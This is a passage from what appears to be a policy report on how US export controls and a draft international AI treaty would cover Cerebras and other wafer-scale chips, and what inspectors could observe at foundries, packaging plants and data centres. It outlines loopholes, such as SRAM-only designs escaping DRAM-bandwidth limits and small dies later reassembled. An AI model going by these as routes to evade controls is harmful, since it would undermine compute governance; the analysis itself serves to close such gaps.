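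The US export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could apply to the memory for a later Cerebras machine. Its definition covers any DRAM with enough bandwidth per unit area, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM. A DRAM wafer that delivered 1 PB per second to a Cerebras processor would provide about 22 GB per second per square millimetre, so a memory maker that shipped the wafer separately from the processor would probably need a licence.

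For processors, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the dense speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The treaty's drafters use it too. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and a WSE-3 scores

15,625 × 16 = 250,000.

The main control, 3A090.a, begins at 4,800, so the WSE-3 is 52 times over it. Memory plays no part in the calculation.

A second test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The WSE-3 has a density of only 5.4, compared with 19 for an H100, because half of the wafer is SRAM. If BIS had relied on density alone, its rule would not have covered the WSE-3, the largest AI chip on the market.

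### The foundry rule

A contract chip factory, or foundry, may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. In 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs that should make them investigate an order, one of which was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors but no HBM, so it would not have triggered this warning.

BIS replaced this approach in January 2025. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) explains that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the processor limits. Customers could misstate a chip's performance, and contracts could prevent a foundry from studying the design. A customer could also have a modest die made at one company and build it into a much faster package at another. BIS therefore chose to rely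 on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which are easier to check. The foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

Under the new rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16 nm or finer process falls under 3A090.a. A foundry can overcome the presumption in two main ways:

- BIS has approved or authorized the company that designed the chip.
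- The foundry itself or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The higher limits for chips without HBM do not help Cerebras, because the WSE-3 has 100 times as many transistors as even the 2029 limit allows. One of its 84 fields, cut out and sold separately, would have about 48 billion transistors and still exceed that limit. Cerebras also packages its own wafers, so it would have to rely on its status as a designer. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

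### Which rules apply in late 2026

The processor, memory and foundry controls all remain in force, but BIS does not enforce all of them everywhere. In January 2025 it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to almost any country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but it had not formally removed it from the regulations by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect regardless of BIS's enforcement policy.

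In practice, BIS enforces the licence requirement for certain groups of countries, including China, and for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, it confirmed that the requirement covers those companies. Wise (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity left by the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule.

This partial enforcement weakens the foundry rule. Miller Chevalier says the rule is still in effect, but its worldwide licence requirement is in the same paragraph of the regulations that BIS now enforces only for some countries. A foundry could presume that a chip is controlled and still deliver it to an unvetted customer in one of the other countries without facing enforcement. The House Select Committee on China has warned about sales to companies that act as fronts for Chinese buyers, and such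 a company could order an SRAM chip as easily as a GPU.

### Newer rules that measure DRAM bandwidth

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also considered memory bandwidth when it reviews licence applications for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS can judge an application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. BIS normally refuses applications for faster chips.

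The WSE-3 fails on speed, with 12 times the permitted TPP, but it would easily pass on DRAM bandwidth. BIS excludes DRAM that a chip reaches over a network if that traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth, so the wafer's DRAM bandwidth may count as zero. Even if BIS counted all 150 GB per second of the wafer's outside connection, that would be about 2% of the limit. The limit does not cover the wafer's SRAM bandwidth, which is more than 3,000 times the permitted DRAM figure.

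A smaller SRAM chip could take advantage of this. Suppose Cerebras made a chip from one column of the WSE-3's grid, which is seven of its 84 fields. Its TPP would be about 20,800, just under the limit, and it would need no DRAM. Its cores could read SRAM at about 1.75 PB per second, 270 times the limit for DRAM. But it would have only 3.7 GB of memory, so a large model would need hundreds of these chips. A new design also would not currently qualify, because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory test every shipment and show that sales to China will not delay American orders.

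The US government uses the same two measures to decide which imported chips face a 25% tariff. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one category covers products with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth above a set minimum. A chip that uses only SRAM has no DRAM bandwidth, so it would fall outside this category however fast it is.

### Cerebras's licences for the United Arab Emirates

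Cerebras has needed export licences for its largest foreign market, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (December 2025) described G42, an AI company, as Cerebras's biggest customer. In October 2023, BIS extended its processor controls to a group of countries that then included the UAE.

Cerebras' wafer-scale systems were subject to US export controls even though they lack HBM. The company's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, says it obtained licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Cerebras and its customers had to accept strict security and compliance conditions to prevent diversion or misuse. BIS can revoke a licence if they break those conditions, even after Cerebras has built the machines.

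Since 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has allowed UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then or BIS extends it. The rule's list of companies also names eight American ones, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Cerebras or MBZUAI. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organizations that receive government grants, so MBZUAI probably still needs its licence. Cerebras would also need a licence, or its own approval, to send wafers to a data centre it ran in the UAE.

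Some permits also limit quantity, and the number of wafer-scale chips a limit allows depends on how officials compare different chips. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That would be about 5,000 WSE-3s if officials compared chips by dense 16-bit speed, or about 229,000 if they compared them by fast memory.

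### Which definitions survive a change of design

Speed is the most reliable basis for a legal definition. It covers GPUs, uncut wafers and reassembled wafers, and BIS has already used it to control Cerebras machines. However, a foundry cannot easily measure it, and a company could export the parts of a fast machine separately. A 100 mm² die with the same speed per area as Tesla's D1 would have a TPP of about 900, below every threshold in 3A090, but a packaging company could join 160 of them into something as fast as a Dojo tile.

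The foundry rule deals with this by counting the transistors in the finished package. This also makes chips that replace HBM with SRAM easier to catch, because SRAM uses six transistors per bit. The WSE-3's 44 GB of SRAM takes about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the chip's total. A package with 40 billion transistors could hold at most 0.8 GB of SRAM, even with no processing circuits. But transistor counts also cover large chips that have nothing to do with AI, so BIS still needs its lists of trusted designers.

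Whether a memory limit covers the WSE-3 depends on what it counts as memory. A capacity limit covers the chip only if it includes the DDR5 outside the package, and a DRAM bandwidth limit does not cover it at all. Adding SRAM bandwidth to the DRAM figure would not work well either, because ordinary processors also have very fast SRAM on the die. Memory can still serve as an additional test, as long as a chip that exceeds the speed limit remains controlled whatever its memory.

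A definition based on HBM or CoWoS is the easiest to avoid, because a designer only has to build the chip without it. The treaty's drafters could keep HBM as one sign of an AI chip, but their annex should set a process and transistor threshold for chips at the factory and a speed threshold for finished machines.

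## What inspectors could observe, from the chip factory to the data centre

A legal definition of a wafer-scale chip helps only if inspectors can find the chips it covers. These chips don't go through memory-stacking plants or CoWoS lines, so inspectors would have to look at the other places a wafer passes through. The table shows what a 100-day training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would require, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates. It includes Tesla's Dojo because its tiles are the best-documented example of a system-on-wafer, although Tesla never planned a Dojo of this size.

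| | WSE-3 wafers | Dojo tiles | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished processors | 9,300 | 16,000 | 146,000 |
| Logic wafers, if every die works | 9,300 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| HBM stacks | None | about 107,000 | 730,000 |
| Power at the processors | 230 MW | 240 MW | 100 MW |

### Masks with wires that run off the edge

The earliest sign of a wafer-scale chip is wires that run off the edges of the pattern the factory will print, as they do in Cerebras's design. An inspector could check for these before printing starts by looking only at the pattern's border, so the company would not have to reveal how its cores work.

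Inspectors would still need access to the design files, which chip companies guard closely. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a small group of experts from each country could evaluate designs under strict security and then test randomly chosen finished chips. The aim is to confirm that the chips contain agreed monitoring features, which is much harder than spotting wires across a scribe line. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that matching a scanned chip to its design files is an open research problem.

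Joining neighbouring exposures also has innocent uses. Makers of very large camera and X-ray sensors do it, usually on much older processes. So do makers of large interposers, which contain wiring but usually no transistors. A 5 nm processor with wires leaving on all four sides would be hard to mistake for either.

If the batch-specific masks that Xie and colleagues report exist, the large number of mask orders would be a second trace. Factories usually handle wafers in lots of 25, so if each lot got its own upper-metal masks, 9,300 wafers would require 372 sets. Chipmakers do revise upper metal layers to fix faults, but normally only a few times per product. One hardware manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that a mask change normally needs several sign-offs, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people in the company.

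A different maker might leave neither trace if it rerouted around defects with switches alone, as Cerebras's patent describes, and joined the fields later with a coarser layer of wiring at a packaging plant. A system-on-wafer leaves no special trace at this stage, because the masks for a chip like Tesla's D1 look like those for any other large processor.

### Wafers on the production line

A WSE-3 wafer goes through the same machines as a wafer of phone processors. An inspector with a microscope could see the wires crossing the WSE-3 wafer's scribe lines. Otherwise, the only evidence would be the number of wafers, which is weak evidence.

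A round figure for a large 5 nm factory's output is 100,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate for all advanced wafers in 2025 works out at about 280,000 a month. The 9,300 wafers for the training run would be 9% of the factory's output for one month, or 0.8% for a year. The same run on Turbo wafers would need 4,600, or 0.4% of a year's output. Phone orders probably vary between seasons by more than either yearly share.

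Records for each customer are more useful. Xie and colleagues already estimate TSMC's output for Cerebras from outside, and their estimates rise every quarter through 2026. But Cerebras is easier to track because it is a well-known company with one main product. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. At 72 dies per wafer, that would be about 28,000 wafers, three times as many as the training run needs. TSMC presumably had a customer's name for each of those orders, so inspectors would need to know what each design is as well as who ordered it.

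The verification literature proposes checking designs at the factory. Scher and Thiergart rate the factory inspections they propose as highly feasible within a year if governments are strongly committed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more cautious. It includes checking that a factory makes only authorized designs, but says factory inspections would take significant effort to put into practice. It considers a factory shutdown easier to verify, because satellites and electricity records can show it. Neither would reveal what a working factory is making.

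Inspectors would have few places to visit. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It that is closely related to the draft treaty's own commentary, says that probably only two or three plants support TSMC's 5 nm process.

Wafer counts would be much stronger evidence in a country with little advanced production. If its wafer-scale chips were as fast as Cerebras's older, 7 nm WSE-2, the training run would need about 19,300 wafers. That is nearly a month's output for a factory producing 20,000 wafers a month, or 8% of its annual output.

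For a system-on-wafer, inspectors would see ordinary wafers of large dies. The 16,000 Dojo tiles need 400,000 D1 dies, which take about 5,000 wafers if every die works and 9,600 if TSMC uses only the flawless ones.

### Following wafers that nobody cuts

Chip factories routinely ship uncut wafers, because many chipmakers send them to outside firms for testing and cutting. A wafer-scale chip first looks unusual at the next plant, which adds the outer wiring and ships the wafer in one piece. Inspectors at ASE, which does this work for Cerebras, could see this directly or find it in the plant's job records.

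*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for watching factory gates. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Wafers are far smaller. A carrier for 25 of them is roughly a 40 cm cube, so all 372 carriers for the training run would fit in one 20-foot shipping container. Each carrier holds the equivalent of 395 H100s. Inspectors would have to identify the contents of each one, because they would learn very little from weighing lorries.

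Inspectors would depend on a chain of custody, in which each company records what it receives, stores and passes on. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and its technical body must approve each transfer, which inspectors may watch. The inspection procedure in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares serial numbers at a site with an official list, so it works only if someone has kept a good list.

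Cerebras's supply chain has only four stops before the data centre, and each wafer stays in one piece throughout, so inspectors could more easily reconcile the counts from each stop. If Xie and colleagues are right that nearly every wafer is usable, the number of wafers TSMC ships should almost equal the number of finished machines plus the number of wafers still in stock.

Ordinary dies are harder to account for precisely than wafer-scale chips. The 2,000 wafers needed for the H100s contain about 146,000 dies, so an error of five percentage points in the estimated yield would leave about 7,300 unaccounted for, unless inspectors also counted the dies after testing.

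A wafer can still break or fail during assembly. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Factories usually mark a wafer's serial number near its rim, which Cerebras trims away, so the company would need to record which wafer went into which engine block.

### What the assembly line looks like

An inspector who watched Cerebras press a whole wafer between its connector and cold plate would have little doubt that the product was a wafer-scale chip. Cerebras does this work in Sunnyvale, so access to one building would cover its current production.

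Other industries also handle whole wafers. Some high-voltage power equipment uses switches made from a single uncut wafer, up to about 150 mm across, clamped between metal plates. These switches lack a processor's fine wiring. Chip factories test wafers on temperature-controlled metal plates, touching them with thousands of contacts at once, and release each wafer after the test.

Another maker of wafer-scale chips would need some way to cope with silicon and circuit boards expanding by different amounts, and to bring in current and remove heat across a very wide chip. It could do so without copying Cerebras's connector or sliding cold plate. An inspector should therefore expect unusual assembly equipment, but not necessarily the kind Cerebras uses.

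Dojo's assembly is harder to recognize because it resembles the packaging of phone chips until the final steps, when TSMC leaves the carrier whole and attaches power regulators to it. The 16,000 carriers for the training run would equal less than 3% of the roughly 600,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates went through CoWoS in 2025, so counting carriers alone would again give weak evidence. But inspectors monitoring advanced packaging plants would already be present where the assembly takes place.

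Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate ways to verify an agreement, since both are simple and can begin quickly. They warn that it is unclear how reliable these methods are, and that this depends partly on how many people know about a project. Wafer-scale assembly probably needs fewer workers than the long supply chain for HBM accelerators, but its workers would know exactly what they were building.

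### Orders for unusual parts

With 84 Vicor power modules in each CS-3, the machines for the training run would need

9,300 × 84 ≈ 781,000 modules.

Inspectors could use Vicor's sales records for its power modules to set an upper limit on the number of CS-3s, much as they could use HBM shipments for other accelerators. The modules are custom-made, so few should go to anyone other than Cerebras. This would work only for the CS-3, because the CS-4 delivers power differently.

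For an unknown maker, inspectors could look instead at the total current that a customer's modules can supply. Any 25 kW chip running at 1 volt needs 25,000 amperes, and a Dojo tile needs 18,000. This sign is less specific, because the H100s for the same run would also need a large current. They would draw about 100 MW at a similar voltage, or some 100 million amperes, compared with about 230 million for the wafers. Large orders would point to a lot of computing, but inspectors would need to see the shape of the modules and boards to know whether they were for a wafer.

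Other parts vary in how much they reveal:

- **Cold plates and connectors.** A liquid-cooled plate as wide as a wafer could be for test equipment. An order for 9,300 of them, with matching connectors, would be much harder to explain that way.
- **Network converters.** Xie and colleagues identify the twelve converters in each CS-3 as programmable chips from Xilinx, so the run would need about 112,000. Many other products use such chips, including telecoms equipment.
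- **Cooling units.** LiquidStack, which Trane Technologies bought in March 2026, worked with Cerebras on units that can handle the CS-3's unusually high water flow. Its order book would show where customers plan to install the machines.

Baker and colleagues list information from data-centre suppliers as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart think a system for tracking chip materials and components would take one to three years to set up, and they leave open which items are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The Vicor modules in Cerebras's current machines are a good candidate.

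### The data centre from outside

A frontier training run on wafers would be easy to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, and the wafers alone would draw 23 times that. The draft treaty describes data centres above about 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and a single site for the run would far exceed that size.

The 10 MW figure comes from one open analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and intelligence agencies may do better. This uncertainty hardly matters for a 230 MW site.

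A cluster of 64 CS-3s, the number used to train Jais 2, would draw about 1.6 MW. At 40% utilization, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Satellites can therefore help to verify a limit set at the frontier, but inspectors could not rely on them for this treaty's lower limit. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so that verification has to cover small data centres too.

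Wafers use more power than GPUs for the same dense speed. A 10 MW site could run at most 400 WSE-3s, equivalent to about 6,300 H100s, and fewer after accounting for the power used by cooling and servers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of that size could run about 10,000 actual H100s. A satellite search with a fixed power threshold would therefore find wafer sites at a somewhat lower computing capacity than GPU sites.

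Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A 10 MW site can fit into about 2,000 m², and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 m² have a cooling tower. Cerebras's Oklahoma site has an especially large cooling plant for its computing power. Xie and colleagues report that the plant can provide 6,000 tons of refrigeration and chills water to 5°C, before a heat exchanger warms it for the machines. One ton removes about 3.5 kW of heat, so the plant can cool roughly 840 WSE-3s. The training run would need about eleven such plants.

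A row of chillers beside a new AI data centre might suggest wafer-scale chips, because Nvidia's newest racks can do without chillers for more of the year. But older air-cooled data centres, hospitals and factories also use chillers, and another maker of wafer-scale chips might design for warmer water.

Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, and smelters and chip factories also draw steady power. Inspectors would also need utilities to share their records.

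Inspectors cannot identify the processors inside a data centre from satellite observations or power records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss wafer-scale chips, but this part of their analysis relies on heat and power, so it applies to those chips almost unchanged. The factory measures in Scher and Thiergart and in Barnett and colleagues are general enough to include uncut wafers, though neither work gives a test for recognizing one.

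### Inside the data centre

An inspector inside the building could quickly identify a CS-3 by its water flow, which is nearly three times that of Nvidia equipment giving off the same heat. The water stays in a closed loop, so the flow shows up on meters inside the building but not on a water bill. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need only 1.5 to 1.7 litres a minute per kilowatt, close to Nvidia's figure, so water flow would not distinguish that model.

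Power draw is a better guide to what the newer machines can do. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a wafer whether it runs as a WSE-3 or a Turbo, but they could tell by measuring its power draw, which is about 25 kW for the WSE-3 and up to 45 kW for the Turbo. The difference matters because the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster falls between the two chips' speeds. Tesla's tiles, which draw about 15 kW each, would also stand out inside a data centre.

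Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a site's total power use with the amount its declared chips should need. On a 230 MW site, an error of 1% is 2.3 MW, enough to power 92 WSE-3s or about 1,450 H100-equivalents. A meter on each row would be far more sensitive, because adding an eleventh CS-3 to a row of ten raises the row's power use by 10%.

Inspectors would also check serial numbers. There are only 9,300 WSE-3s to check, compared with 146,000 H100s. At five minutes per chip, ten inspectors could check all the WSE-3s in about two weeks, while the H100s would take about thirty weeks. But each WSE-3 they missed would be equivalent to almost 16 H100s, and each Turbo to almost 32.

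For random checks, these effects cancel out. If 1,000 H100-equivalents were missing from the site, that would be about 63 of 9,300 wafers or 1,000 of 146,000 H100s, which is 0.7% either way. In both cases, inspectors would have to look for about 440 randomly chosen serial numbers to have a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

The advantage of a smaller count also shrinks if inspectors count whole machines. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the run would need about 18,000 servers, only twice the number of CS-3s. With the latest equipment, it would need about 1,500 CS-4 racks but only 900 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each.

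Wafers are still easiest to verify by counting every chip. The draft treaty would make a full count necessary, because two missed WSE-3s or a single missed Turbo would exceed its limit.
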